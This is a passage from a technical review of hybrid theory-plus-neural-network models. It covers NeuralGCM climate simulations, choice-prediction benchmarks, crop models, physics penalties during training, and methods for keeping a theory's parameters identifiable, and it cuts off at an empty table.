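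dL/dw = (2/T) Σₜ Σₖ﹤ₜ [xₜ − xₜ(reference)] × (dxₜ/daₖ) × (∂aₖ/∂w)

The last factor is the usual gradient of a network. The middle one measures how much a change in the network's output at step k alters the state at step t, and computing it requires differentiating the simulator through all the steps in between. If each step multiplies the effect of an output by 0.99, 61% of it remains after 50 steps. In a chaotic system, where small differences might grow by 5% per step, the effect is about 130 times larger after 100 steps. The gradients can then become too large to be useful, which limits the length of the simulations used for training.

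Many simulators in daily use are Fortran or C++ programs that cannot supply these derivatives. Shu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Sounding the Black Box*, train the network from ordinary forward runs instead. Their method, FORGE, first improves the weights along a few directions that change the network's output most usefully. It then makes small changes to the outputs, records how later states respond and fits a linear approximation to the response. The approximation shows which outputs would have reduced the error of the whole trajectory, and ordinary training moves the network towards them.

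Shu and colleagues tested FORGE on five simulations with coarse grids, using finer ones as the reference. In a simulation of two mixed substances separating, training on one-step errors reduced the coarse simulation's mean squared error by 41%. Starting from that same network, FORGE brought the reduction to 91%, which was 97% of the improvement that exact derivatives gave. The gap between 41% and 91% shows how much online training can add, though a more carefully designed offline network might have narrowed it. Across all five tests, FORGE reduced the error by 50% to 96%, and its simulations stayed stable for 8 to 12 times the length of the training runs.

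### NeuralGCM

*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) presents NeuralGCM, a model of the global atmosphere and the best-known hybrid of this kind. A general circulation model (GCM) divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves equations for the movement of air. Clouds are smaller than the cells, so conventional GCMs represent them with approximate formulas that modellers tune by hand. NeuralGCM keeps the equations of motion and replaces these formulas with a neural network.

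The physical core computes how air, heat and moisture move under gravity and the Earth's rotation. It tracks seven quantities: temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud ice, cloud liquid and two that describe the horizontal wind. The network adds the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion to the rates at which these quantities change. It handles one vertical column of air at a time and uses the same weights everywhere. Its inputs are the state of the column, how that state changes horizontally, incoming sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice. To save computing time, the model typically keeps the network's rates fixed for 30 simulated minutes at a time.

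Kochkov's group wrote the core in a language that supports automatic differentiation, and trained the network on ERA5 by running the hybrid through hundreds of steps. They began with 6-hour forecasts and gradually lengthened them to 3 days for the single-forecast versions and 5 days for the ensemble versions. Starting with short forecasts was critical because early in training the models were inaccurate over several days and unstable over long runs.

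The loss for single forecasts also changes with the forecast length. A squared error penalizes a slightly misplaced storm twice, once where the model put it and once where it really was, so it favors blurry forecasts. The squared error therefore leaves out more fine detail at longer lead times, and an extra term rewards forecasts with a realistic amount of it.

NeuralGCM and the pure network GraphCast were the most accurate for the first one to three days across 732 forecasts from 2020, a year the training data did not include. The NeuralGCM ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on CRPS for almost all variables and lead times up to 15 days. NeuralGCM's single forecasts were sharper than those of pure networks but blurrier than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. NeuralGCM also kept a more realistic balance between wind and pressure than GraphCast. GraphCast's errors tended to grow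 over the five years after the training data ended, but NeuralGCM's did not.

### Stability over decades

For climate simulations, Kochkov and colleagues gave NeuralGCM the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice and had it simulate the atmosphere. In a simulated year it produced 83 tropical cyclones, compared with 86 in ERA5 and 40 in a much more detailed physics-based model whose output was converted to the same coarse grid. Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity*, later used NeuralGCM to predict cyclone activity a season ahead.

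NeuralGCM stayed stable in 35 of 37 two-year runs but in only 22 of 37 forty-year runs. Those 22 runs all reproduced the observed global warming trend and had smaller regional temperature biases than 22 conventional climate models. The comparison leaves out the 15 runs that failed, so it measures NeuralGCM's accuracy only in stable runs, and a user would have to expect about two in five forty-year runs to fail.

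A later version of NeuralGCM is much more stable. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, trained it on satellite measurements of rainfall as well as ERA5. Offline training could hardly use such data, because its targets are rates of change, which satellites do not measure. Earlier schemes therefore learned from detailed simulations and inherited their biases. Online training needs only a model output to compare with the measurement. The new version uses a small added network to predict rain and calculates evaporation from the water budget of each column, so the two always match the change in the column's water.

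All 37 twenty-year runs of this version were stable, as were 731 of 732 runs of 22 years. Its average error in mean rainfall was 0.45 millimetres a day, 40% below the 0.74 for 37 conventional models. It also forecast rainfall better than ECMWF's ensemble on all 15 forecast days, including when checked against a rainfall record it had not trained on, but it was worse on other variables. The stability came partly from selection, because Yuval and colleagues trained about 50 to 100 models to find one that was reliably stable. They expect that finding another would mean training tens more.

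Users of earlier versions also add safeguards by hand. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) holds the global average surface pressure constant, which prevents the model from gaining or losing air.

*HybridOM* (2026) extends the approach to the ocean. It adds neural networks to a differentiable physical model and reports state-of-the-art accuracy and long-term stability.

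### Warmer oceans

Training a climate model on forecasts of a few days tunes it only for processes that show up within days. Kochkov and colleagues expect that slower effects, such as changes in clouds that amplify or dampen warming, will probably need other training methods. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, warns that a lower short-range error does not guarantee a smaller climate bias or a more accurate response to greenhouse gases.

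A standard test of that response is to raise the sea surface temperature everywhere by the same amount and rerun the simulation. Nobody has observed such a world, so researchers compare the result with conventional climate models. In the 2024 study, NeuralGCM showed some of the expected changes at +1 and +2 K, but at +4 K its response differed from what was expected, and the simulations drifted.

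*The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Zhang and Merlis, 2025) compared how NeuralGCM, two pure machine-learning models (ACE2 and cBottle) and a conventional model respond to 2 K of warming. In theory, land warms more than the sea, and the upper air in the tropics warms more than the surface. NeuralGCM reproduced both effects. ACE2 cooled some land areas, cBottle warmed the land too little, and both underestimated the warming of the upper air. Global rainfall rose by about the expected 3% per degree in all the models.

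Zhang and Merlis suggest that the physical core may explain NeuralGCM's advantage, but the models' training also differed. ACE2 simulated more warming over land when its developers trained it on physics-based simulations of several climates, which is evidence that training matters too. Comparing the same network with and without the core would separate the two explanations.

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, ran longer tests with the newer version of NeuralGCM, simulating 36 years with three runs at each temperature. The global average changes per degree of ocean warming were:

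| Change per degree | Conventional models, +4 K | NeuralGCM, +2 K | NeuralGCM, +4 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | +1.05 K | +0.97 K | +0.75 K |
| Rainfall | +3.4% | +4.2% | +4.1% |

Chen and colleagues call the global responses comparable, which is true at +2 K, but at +4 K the air near the surface warms by 3.0 K in NeuralGCM and 4.2 K in the conventional models. The missing land component probably explains part of this gap. The wind patterns differ more. For each degree of warming, the southern jet stream moves 0.38 degrees of latitude towards the pole in the conventional models and 0.64 degrees towards the equator in NeuralGCM.

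When only the sea warms, NeuralGCM also cools the air above the tropical troposphere far too much. In the real world, that layer has cooled mainly because carbon dioxide rose and ozone declined, and the oceans warmed over the same period. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input, so it probably learned to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere. The physical core cannot prevent this error because the network supplies the heating and cooling rates.

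Adding carbon dioxide as an input does not fully solve the problem. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight AI climate models that includes two versions of NeuralGCM, excluded carbon dioxide during training because a network can use its steady rise to tell the date and so learn when past events, such as strong El Niños, occurred. The models simulated 1979–2024 about as well as a conventional model, though some underestimated the warming trend. In tests with oceans 2 and 4 K warmer, their predictions diverged.

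One hybrid has done better at +4 K. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the cloud and convection formulas of the climate model CAM with networks that reproduce a more detailed version, SPCAM. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026), the hybrid matched SPCAM as closely in the warm climate as in today's, without any training data from a warmer climate. This is encouraging evidence that a learned term can extrapolate, but SPCAM is itself a simulation, so the result does not show whether its response to warming is right.

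### A learned term for a missing reaction

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HyCOP*, test a learned correction on a problem where the missing physics is known. A substance with concentration u moves through a fluid according to

∂u/∂t = −c·∇u + DΔu + r u(1 − u)

The flow carries the substance along (advection), it spreads out (diffusion), and it reacts, growing wherever it is present until u reaches 1.

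HyCOP applies the three processes one at a time instead of adding their rates. A small learned policy with about 50 to 100 parameters sets the order and the durations. To predict the state at time 0.5, for example, the policy runs advection for 0.20, diffusion for 0.06, advection again for 0.16 and the reaction for 0.08. All three processes actually act the whole time, so the durations are fitted settings and do not measure how long each process lasts. A prediction takes a few operations instead of many small steps, so errors have fewer chances to compound.

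Zhao's group first gave HyCOP only advection and diffusion and tested it on data that included the reaction. The error relative to the size of the true field was 0.181, and it was concentrated where the reaction dominated. They then trained a network on the discrepancy, using 120 simulated trajectories, and relearned only the policy. The relative error fell to 0.044, and the policy used the network where the reaction was strong. With a numerical solver for the true reaction term, the error was 0.021. The learned term removed about 86% of the extra error from omitting the reaction, but the remaining error was still about twice that with the true term.

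In the same experiments, replacing equations with networks made the error grow more under distribution shift. With numerical solvers for all three processes, the error rose only from 0.021 to 0.029 outside the training range. When one network handled both advection and diffusion and a solver handled the reaction, it rose from 0.038 to 0.136. With a separate network for each process, it rose from 0.024 to 0.390, although this version was nearly as accurate as the solvers within the training range.

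## How much accuracy the theory adds

Most of the hybrids described so far predict better than their theories alone. This is fairly easy to achieve, because a flexible network can correct much of what a theory leaves out. Beating the network alone is harder, and the margin varies widely. The best hybrid led the network by about one percentage point on the Singapore travel survey, while delta-learning cut the network's error on chemical reaction barriers by more than a third. Much of this variation depends on how much data the network has and how wrong the theory is.

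### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error on new data falls as the training set grows. In ordinary linear regression with v parameters, N observations and noise of variance σ², the estimation error is about σ²v/N, and the approximation error is a constant on top. For illustration, let the noise variance be 1 and compare four models:

- a theory with 10 parameters and an approximation error of 0.10
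- a network that behaves like a model with 1,000 free parameters and can fit the truth exactly
- a hybrid whose theory supplies most of the shape, so that the correction needs only 200 parameters
- a hybrid with a tight limit on the correction, which needs only 50 parameters but can remove only half of the theory's error

| Observations | Theory | Network | Hybrid, free correction | Hybrid, limited correction |
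|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.110 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.051 |

With 1,000 observations, the network predicts much worse than the theory, and the tightly limited hybrid is best. By 10,000, the network has caught up with the theory. At 100,000, the network's error is a fifth of the limited hybrid's, and more data will not help that hybrid because its remaining error of 0.05 does not depend on N. The hybrid with a free correction still has a lower error than the network, but only by 0.008, which is less than 1% of the total error including noise.

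The free hybrid's advantage depends on the theory making the remaining task simpler. If the residual is as complicated as the original target, the correction also needs 1,000 parameters and the theory adds nothing.

### Predicting choices between gambles

Until 2021, data sets on risky choice were too small to show the whole curve. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. Each problem offers two gambles, A and B, and a model predicts the share of people who choose A. They trained models on up to about 9,000 problems, tested them on about 1,000 others, and loosened the theoretical restrictions step by step:

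| What the model may learn | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility: a value u(x) for each payoff x, weighted by its probability | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory: u(x) and a weight π(p) for each probability p | 82.3% |
| Anything, using both gambles at once | 84.8% |

In the first two rows, a network learns the curves u and π, and the theory determines how to combine them. The last row is an ordinary network without a theory.

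With fewer than 300 problems, the scale of earlier experiments, the handcrafted theories tended to beat the learned models. The best of them was BEAST, the theory of imagined outcomes behind the BEAST-GB hybrid. It needs little data because it has few adjustable parameters. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, it simulates 4,000 people with six properties each, and its developers fitted only the upper limit of each property's range. With more data, the learned models did better than the theories. The learned version of expected utility beat every handwritten version with only a quarter of the data, and the unrestricted network overtook BEAST.

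The theories were held back because they required each gamble to have a value that did not depend on the alternative. Peterson's group therefore built a hybrid, the mixture of theories, with two utility curves and two probability curves. Two small networks take both gambles as input and determine how to mix the curves. If every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts a fixed, learned probability of choosing the worse gamble. The hybrid had a squared error as low as the unrestricted network's and needed less data, although it predicted slightly fewer majority choices (84.2%). Because its theory let a gamble's value depend on the alternative, its remaining restrictions reduced accuracy very little, even with ample data.

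Later work on the same data shows that a neural network was hardly needed to fit the curves of prospect theory. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), an automated search for short formulas found a version of prospect theory that predicts 82.4% of majority choices, as many as the version with learned curves. The unrestricted network predicts about two percentage points more, a gap that comes from the theory's structure. BEAST-GB outperforms neural networks on a data set of similar size, which shows that a theory can still help with that much data if the model can depart from it.

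### Better theories make better hybrids

The competition that BEAST-GB won had little training data, only 210 problems. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* that, of the 20 entries, the only one without any behavioural theory came 16th. The best entry without machine learning came second, and its error was not significantly higher than the winner's.

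They also tested how much the choice of theory matters. They fitted four classical theories to 182 problems, used each theory's predictions as an input to a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and measured the mean squared error on 48 new problems. They had fitted BEAST to a wider range of choices, including ones made after feedback. They expected BEAST to be at a disadvantage, because its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback and this test covered only choices made without feedback.

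| Theory | Theory alone | Theory as an input to the trees |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Prospect theory with random choice | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Prospect theory without randomness | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

Every theory predicted better when the trees used it as an input, but BEAST without the trees beat every hybrid built on another theory. With this little data, finding a better theory improved accuracy more than adding a learner to a mediocre one. A theory's own error was an imperfect guide to its usefulness as an input. Prospect theory without randomness did worse than decision by sampling when each was used alone, but it was the better input. Trees can rescale a theory's predictions, so a theory is useful to them if it gives different values to problems that people treat differently. A theory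 that always predicted the opposite of BEAST would have been just as useful to the trees.

### Newer networks for human behaviour

Networks have since beaten handcrafted models in other tasks. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025), a deep network trained on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games predicted choices better than the leading theories. The researchers then modified the network to make it interpretable. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) compares seven networks with the standard cognitive model of a task in which people decide when to explore. The standard model assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of 58% to the option people chose, and the best network assigned 65%. The standard model has only a few parameters, so it treats any regular pattern outside its equations as random noise.

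Such comparisons can now use a pretrained network instead of one trained from scratch. Centaur is a language model with 70 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned on human behaviour. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that language models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters can match a reproduction of Centaur on people who were not in their training data. These models have general knowledge from pretraining on text, which may supply some of what a theory supplies in a hybrid. Beating a network trained from scratch therefore doesn't show that a hybrid's theory is the best source of prior knowledge.

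### Grapes and wheat

The most direct recent comparison of designs comes from farming. Solow, Pesantez-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Modeling Framework for Crop Prediction Tasks via Dynamic Parameter Calibration*, compared a crop model, a network and several hybrids on three tasks. Two of them use measurements from up to 32 grape varieties in Washington State between 1988 and 2025:

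- Growth stages: the dates on which buds open, flowers bloom and grapes begin to ripen, with 8 to 21 years of data per variety.
- Cold hardiness: the temperature that kills half of the dormant buds, with 43 to 797 measurements per variety.
- Wheat yield: simulated data for ten varieties, with ten years each.

The crop model for growth stages adds up each day's warmth above a base temperature until the total reaches a threshold, when the next stage begins. With a base of 10 °C and a threshold of 100, the model predicts the next stage on the 13th day of a run of 18 °C days. Solow's group held out two seasons per variety for testing and repeated the experiment with five different splits. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, and those given in days cover all three growth stages together.

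| Model | Growth stages (days) | Cold hardiness (°C) | Simulated wheat (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop model that growers use | 18.6 | 2.03 | – |
| Crop model refitted by gradient descent | 12.2 | 1.88 | 12.7 |
| Network alone | 8.2 | 1.30 | 31.6 |
| Residual hybrid | 15.0 | 1.49 | 14.1 |
| Network with a theory penalty in training | 8.6 | 1.30 | 36.6 |
| Crop model with a learned temperature response | 9.8 | 3.45 | – |
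| Crop model with parameters set daily by a network | 7.6 | 1.21 | 10.6 |

The residual hybrid was less accurate than the network alone on both real tasks. On growth stages it was also less accurate than the refitted crop model, partly because its own crop model was fitted with older search methods rather than gradient descent. The residual is also hard to learn on this task because a growth stage changes on a single day. If the crop model predicts bloom ten days early, the residual is −1 for those ten days and zero before and after, so the network has to learn both the predicted date and the real one, while a network alone has to learn only the real one. The training differed as well, since the network alone chose between four classes with cross-entropy while the hybrid minimised squared error. On cold hardiness, which changes gradually and where both models used squared error, the hybrid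 was much closer to the network in accuracy.

On simulated wheat the result reversed, and the residual hybrid had less than half the network's error. The crop model itself generated these data with constant parameters, so the theory's equations were exactly right. Refitting the crop model gave an even lower error, so the learned correction probably added error.

The best model on all three tasks keeps the crop model's equations and uses a network to set their parameters each day from the weather. It can never predict a vine going back from bloom to bud break, as the network alone sometimes does. Solow and colleagues report error reductions of 60% and 40% on the two grape tasks compared with the models growers use. The reductions are 38% and 36% compared with the refitted crop models, but only 6 to 7% compared with the network alone, and this last difference is not statistically significant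 for cold hardiness.

They also trained the models on 1 to 15 seasons per variety. The parameter-setting hybrid was the most accurate throughout, and the crop models beat the networks only when there were few seasons. In another experiment they limited how far each parameter could move in a day. With a limit of 0.001% of the parameter's allowed range, the hybrid was about as inaccurate as an ordinary crop model, but with a limit of 1% it came close to its full accuracy. A limit that is too tight thus causes a permanent loss of accuracy like that of the fourth model in the illustration.

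### Theory as a training penalty

Two other 2026 studies test imperfect theories, but they add the theory to the training loss as a penalty, as the lake-temperature model does. A weight λ sets how much disagreement with the theory counts relative to errors on the data.

The finished network predicts without running the theory, so these results do not directly show whether adding a learned correction to a theory's output works. The penalty also handles a wrong theory differently. Suppose the true value is y, the theory predicts t, and the penalty is the squared distance from t. The prediction that minimises the loss is then

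(y + λt) / (1 + λ)

If the truth is 10 and the theory predicts 14, the network learns 10.4 with λ = 0.1, 12 with λ = 1 and 13.6 with λ = 10. Unlimited data would not change these values. In a residual design, a flexible network with enough data can learn to subtract 4 from the theory's prediction.

In *SciML in the Wild*, Anand, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast GDP, growth, inflation, government debt and external debt in 23 countries. They penalised forecasts that broke rules of thumb, such as that growth returns to its average and that GDP changes smoothly, rather than an established economic theory. The same network forecast better in most countries without the penalty. A smoothness rule is wrong during crises, when forecasts matter most, because it pulls the forecast towards a steady path while output is falling.

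The study also includes a residual design, in which a network corrects a handwritten rate of change. A network that learned the whole rate of change did better than this hybrid in 18 of 23 countries. Deleting the network from the hybrid also improved its forecasts in 18 countries, so the correction was mostly fitting noise. Training was unstable as well, and scores varied between random starting points almost six times more for the hybrid than for the pure network on average, mainly because of a few countries such as Peru. Doumèche (2025) notes in *Physics-informed machine learning*, a thesis on the statistics of such methods, that adding physical knowledge often makes a model harder to optimise in practice.

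These forecasts were poor in absolute terms. Most models did worse than always predicting the average of the test period, and ARIMA, a simple statistical method that extrapolates each series from its own recent values, beat all the networks in 22 of 23 countries. The shortest series had 35 annual values, which left 24 for training and 6 for testing. The study is good evidence that a carelessly built theory can hurt accuracy, but it provides little evidence about hybrids built on sound theories.

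Nai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Batch Crystallization Under Uncertainty Using Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, used a much better theory. They simulated paracetamol crystallizing in a cooling solution. The equations describe how quickly crystals appear and grow, which depends on how far the concentration exceeds the solubility. The one known flaw was that the solubility was 10% off in the equations used for the penalty.

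With 60 training runs and λ between 1 and 10, the test error was more than ten times lower than without the penalty. With λ above 10, the error rose again as the network followed the wrong solubility. With 10 runs or fewer, all the models had similar errors, which the simple learning curves would not predict. This may be because the network had to learn the equations' six unknown constants from the same few runs.

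The best weight also depends on the measurements. In a separate test with 10 runs measured only at the start and end, the best λ was 10,000. Without a penalty, the network predicted a smooth line between the two points and missed the burst of crystal formation. With λ = 10¹⁰, it satisfied the equations with a trivial solution that ignored the measurements.

The crop study's penalty did not help on any task, even on wheat, where the theory was right. The penalty compared the network with the crop model only on days with training data. If the crop model fits those days well, the penalty gives the network the same information as the data. A penalty can add more when it covers conditions without measurements, as the density rule in the lake model does.

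### Making a fair comparison

Weak comparisons can make a hybrid look better or worse than it is. Nai's group did not tune the size or learning rate of its networks, so a better-tuned network without the penalty might have closed part of the gap. Like Wang, Mo and Zhao with δ, it also compared values of λ by their test error, which favours the best one. Anand's group trained ARIMA on the validation years too, but for the networks it used those years only to decide when to stop training.

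Small test sets are just as common. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) follows a sound procedure, with 900 problems for training and validation and a fixed test set that is not used to choose settings. But the test set has only 100 problems, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. In the competition with 60 test problems, 14 entries were not significantly worse than the winner.

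A fair comparison of a hybrid with its parts needs the following:

1. Refit the theory on the same data with a good optimiser. In the crop study, this alone cut the error on growth stages by a third.
2. Give the network alone the same inputs, loss and tuning effort as the hybrid, and include a pretrained network where one exists.
3. Include simple baselines. For simulated choices in a learning task, *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) fits four of them, including how often people repeat their last choice, on the training data only and freezes them before the test.
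4. Choose δ, λ and the stopping point on validation data.
5. Split the data by whatever will be new when people use the model. If the crop study held out different years for different varieties, a network could have learned a test year's timing from the other varieties.
6. Test several sample sizes and random starting points, and report the uncertainty of the difference between models.

### When the evidence favours a hybrid

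A hybrid is most likely to beat a network when there are too few data to train the network alone but enough to learn a correction to the theory. Examples are grape varieties with a few seasons of records and molecules that need long calculations. In chess, where training positions are plentiful, Stockfish's developers found that their handcrafted function added only about 2 Elo points.

The theory must also get the structure of the problem right, even if its numbers are off. Equations for crystal growth helped despite a 10% error in one curve, while rules of thumb about national economies hurt. The network must be free to correct the theory where it is wrong, which helped both Peterson's mixture of theories and the crop model with daily parameters. A residual design works better when the theory's errors change smoothly, as with molecular energies, than when the target changes in sudden steps,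 as with growth stages. When the outcome is very noisy, as in travel surveys, a real advantage may be too small to measure.

Before building a hybrid, a modeller can check whether the network is short of data by training it on half of the data and then on all of it. If the error falls sharply, the network is still short of data and a good theory can probably help. If the error barely changes, the theory would have to supply something the network cannot learn from its inputs, and better inputs may help more.

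## Dividing the credit between theory and network

A flexible network can make the parameters of a hybrid's theory arbitrary, even when the hybrid predicts well. This hardly matters for a weather forecast, but a transport planner uses the parameters to estimate how much travellers would pay to save an hour, and a hydrologist uses them to estimate how quickly a soil drains.

### One fit, many parameter values

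Suppose that reality follows y = 2x + 0.5x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no measurement noise. The theory is θx, so it lacks the curved term. The hybrid adds a network that also receives x:

prediction = θx + network(x)

For any θ, the network can learn exactly what is left, which is (2 − θ)x + 0.5x².

| θ | What the network has to learn | Root-mean-square size of the correction |
|---|---|---|
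| 2 | 0.5x² | 0.22 |
| 2.375 | 0.5x² − 0.375x | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.5x² − 3x | 1.52 |

All three hybrids fit perfectly, and more data would not distinguish them. The theory alone does not have this problem, since only θ = 2.375 minimises its squared error. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) describes the difference with the profile loss, the lowest loss that any network weights can reach for a given θ. With a flexible network, the profile loss is almost flat across θ, so θ is not identifiable.

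Joint training still gives a value for θ, but that value depends on where training starts. Suppose the network has one weight m on x and another on x². The parameters θ and m affect the prediction only through their sum, so every step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount. If both start at 0, both end at 1. If θ starts at 5 and m at 0, they end at 3.5 and −1.5. Both hybrids predict perfectly, but neither recovers the true value θ = 2.

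Sheneman (2026), in *The Neural Compiler*, ran into this problem with a simulated pendulum that follows

angular acceleration = −(g/L) × sin(angle) − b × speed

where g is the strength of gravity, L the length of the pendulum and b the friction. The hybrid kept the gravity term, with g/L as a trainable parameter, and a network that received the angle and the speed had to learn the friction. The hybrid's test loss fell to the order of 0.0001, while a plain network and a network that learned the whole rate of change stayed near 0.01. Yet g/L settled at 5.16 instead of 9.81. Anyone who read the parameter would conclude that a one-metre pendulum was 1.9 metres long. The network had learned the missing part of gravity, about −4.65 × sin(angle), along with the friction.

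The hybrid had the lowest test loss only among models that lacked the full equation. When Sheneman fitted the complete equation, with g/L and b as its only parameters, the fit recovered g/L to within 0.08%, and its trajectories had a mean squared error about 80 times lower than the hybrid's.

The two parts can also cancel each other. In *PE-MHL*, Hassaballa and Lazar (2026) fitted a cubic polynomial and a network jointly to noisy samples of a smooth curve. When they trained on prediction error alone, the sum followed the data, but the two parts behaved as inverses and neither resembled the curve.

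### Fitting the theory first

Sequential training gives a unique θ because it fits θ before adding the network. In the example, this value is 2.375, which is wrong because the straight line tilts upwards to make up for part of the missing curve.

The fitted value also depends on the range of the data. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to c, it is 2 + 0.375c. A team with data from 0 to 0.1 would report 2.04, and a team with data from 0 to 2 would report 2.75, although both studied the same system. Sequential training is therefore safest when the part missing from the theory is small or unrelated to the theory's terms.

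Hassaballa and Lazar use a softer version. They fit the polynomial alone, then train it jointly with the network under a penalty of λ × (distance of the polynomial's coefficients from their first fit)². The polynomial kept its shape, and the network learned mainly what the polynomial had missed. But if the network is flexible enough to fit what the theory misses at any θ, the penalty holds the theory at its first fit. In the example, θ would stay at 2.375 for any λ above zero.

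### The smallest possible correction

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, choose among the perfect fits by the size of the network's contribution. Their method, APHYNITY, is for networks that correct a simulation's rate of change, and it solves

minimise ‖network‖ subject to a perfect fit of the observed trajectories

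where ‖network‖ is the root of the summed squared outputs over the training states.

Yin and colleagues prove that a smallest correction exists if the set of functions the theory can produce is proximinal, which means that every possible truth has at least one nearest member in the set. A theory that allowed only values of θ strictly above 2.5 would fail this condition, because θ could always move closer to 2.5 without reaching it. The smallest correction is unique if the set is a Chebyshev set, in which every possible truth has exactly one nearest member. A theory that allowed only θ = 2 or θ = 2.75 would fail this condition, because both values are equally far from 2.375. With squared distances, any closed convex set meets both conditions, including the set of all lines θx.

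In practice the computer cannot impose a perfect fit, so it minimises ‖network‖ + λ × (trajectory error) and raises λ after each round, by more when the trajectory error is large. Yin and colleagues tested this on simulated systems, where they knew the true parameters:

| System | Missing from the theory | Parameter error, theory alone | Parameter error, APHYNITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting and diffusing chemicals | The reaction | 67.6% | 2.3% |
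| Waves | Damping | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Pendulum | Friction | 13.2% | 4.0% |

Joint training without the rule gave an error of 6.4% on the first system. When the theory was complete, the contribution of APHYNITY's network shrank to almost nothing for the chemicals, so the size of that contribution roughly indicates how much the theory leaves out.

In the example with θx, however, the correction is again smallest at θ = 2.375, because minimising the average squared correction is the same calculation as fitting the line alone. The rule finds the true parameter only if the missing part is nearly uncorrelated with the theory's own terms.

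Friction in a pendulum meets this condition. It is proportional to speed, while the theory's term is proportional to sin(angle). Their product, averaged over a run, equals [cos(starting angle) − cos(final angle)] / duration, which approaches zero as the run gets longer. Fitting the frictionless theory alone does worse because its swings never shrink, so the fit distorts the frequency to follow a pendulum that slows down.

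The Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force is αv − βv³ at displacement v, does not meet the condition. Takeishi gave a hybrid the term αv and let a network learn the rest. With a penalty on the size of the correction, the error in α was 0.187, compared with 0.013 for Takeishi's own method, probably because v³ rises and falls with v. For a sinusoidal swing of amplitude A, the correction is smallest when the coefficient of v is α − 0.75βA² instead of α, which is the same kind of error as getting 2.375 instead of 2.

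### Removing the theory's terms from the network

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, study statistical models that combine a few interpretable effects with a neural network. They split the network's function into a linear part and a remainder, and point out that the linear part can move freely between the network and the interpretable model without changing any prediction. They therefore remove that part from the network during training.

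With the theory's inputs in a matrix X, one row per observation, the method multiplies the outputs of the network's last hidden layer by

I − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

which subtracts whatever a linear regression on X could predict. With a single input x, every hidden output h(x) becomes h(x) − cx, where c = Σ h(xᵢ)xᵢ / Σ xᵢ². For h(x) = x² in the example, c is 0.75, and the network can use only x² − 0.75x. Half of that is the correction in the middle row of the table above, so the hybrid has to set θ to 2.375.

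For squared error, θ always takes the value that ordinary regression would give once the network's output is uncorrelated with the theory's terms. The advantage over sequential training is practical, since both parts train together and the network can add inputs such as photographs. To model apartment prices in Munich, Rügamer and colleagues used networks for images and descriptions alongside interpretable effects for rooms and location. The software package described in *deepregression* (2021) finds and removes the overlapping terms automatically.

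The method needs a theory that is a weighted sum of known terms. A bucket model is not linear in its storage constant k, so a hydrologist would have to approximate it by a linear model near the fitted value of k. If the theory has more terms than there are observations, the projection removes the network altogether. Rügamer and colleagues consider this reasonable because the readable effects would not be identifiable otherwise.

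They tested the method on 20 simulated data sets of 1,500 observations for each type of outcome. Each of ten inputs had a linear and a curved effect, and the product of all ten was added as an interaction for the network to learn. The estimated curves followed the true ones except in the noisiest case, where the signal was at most 4% as strong as the noise. The test favoured the method because the inputs were independent and symmetric around zero, which made the product uncorrelated with every effect of a single input, as the projection requires.

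### Different inputs for theory and network

A network that never sees x cannot learn a multiple of x. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, apply this idea to travel choice in a model they call L-MNL, for Learning Multinomial Logit. The utility of an option is

V = logit part(𝒳; β) + network(𝒬; w)

where 𝒳 and 𝒬 are sets of inputs with no members in common. The variables whose coefficients matter, such as time and cost, go to the logit part. If time goes only there, the effect of an extra minute on utility is its coefficient, with nothing to add from the network.

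Sifringer and colleagues tested the model on simulated people who chose between two options with the utility −p + 0.5a + 0.5b + q × c. The modeller knows about p, a and b but not about the interaction between q and c. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time fitting the models to 1,000 choices and testing them on 200 others. The last column shows how often a test at the 5% level did not reject the true coefficients.

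| Model | Test choices predicted correctly | Average error in the coefficient of p | Average error in the coefficient of a | True values not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
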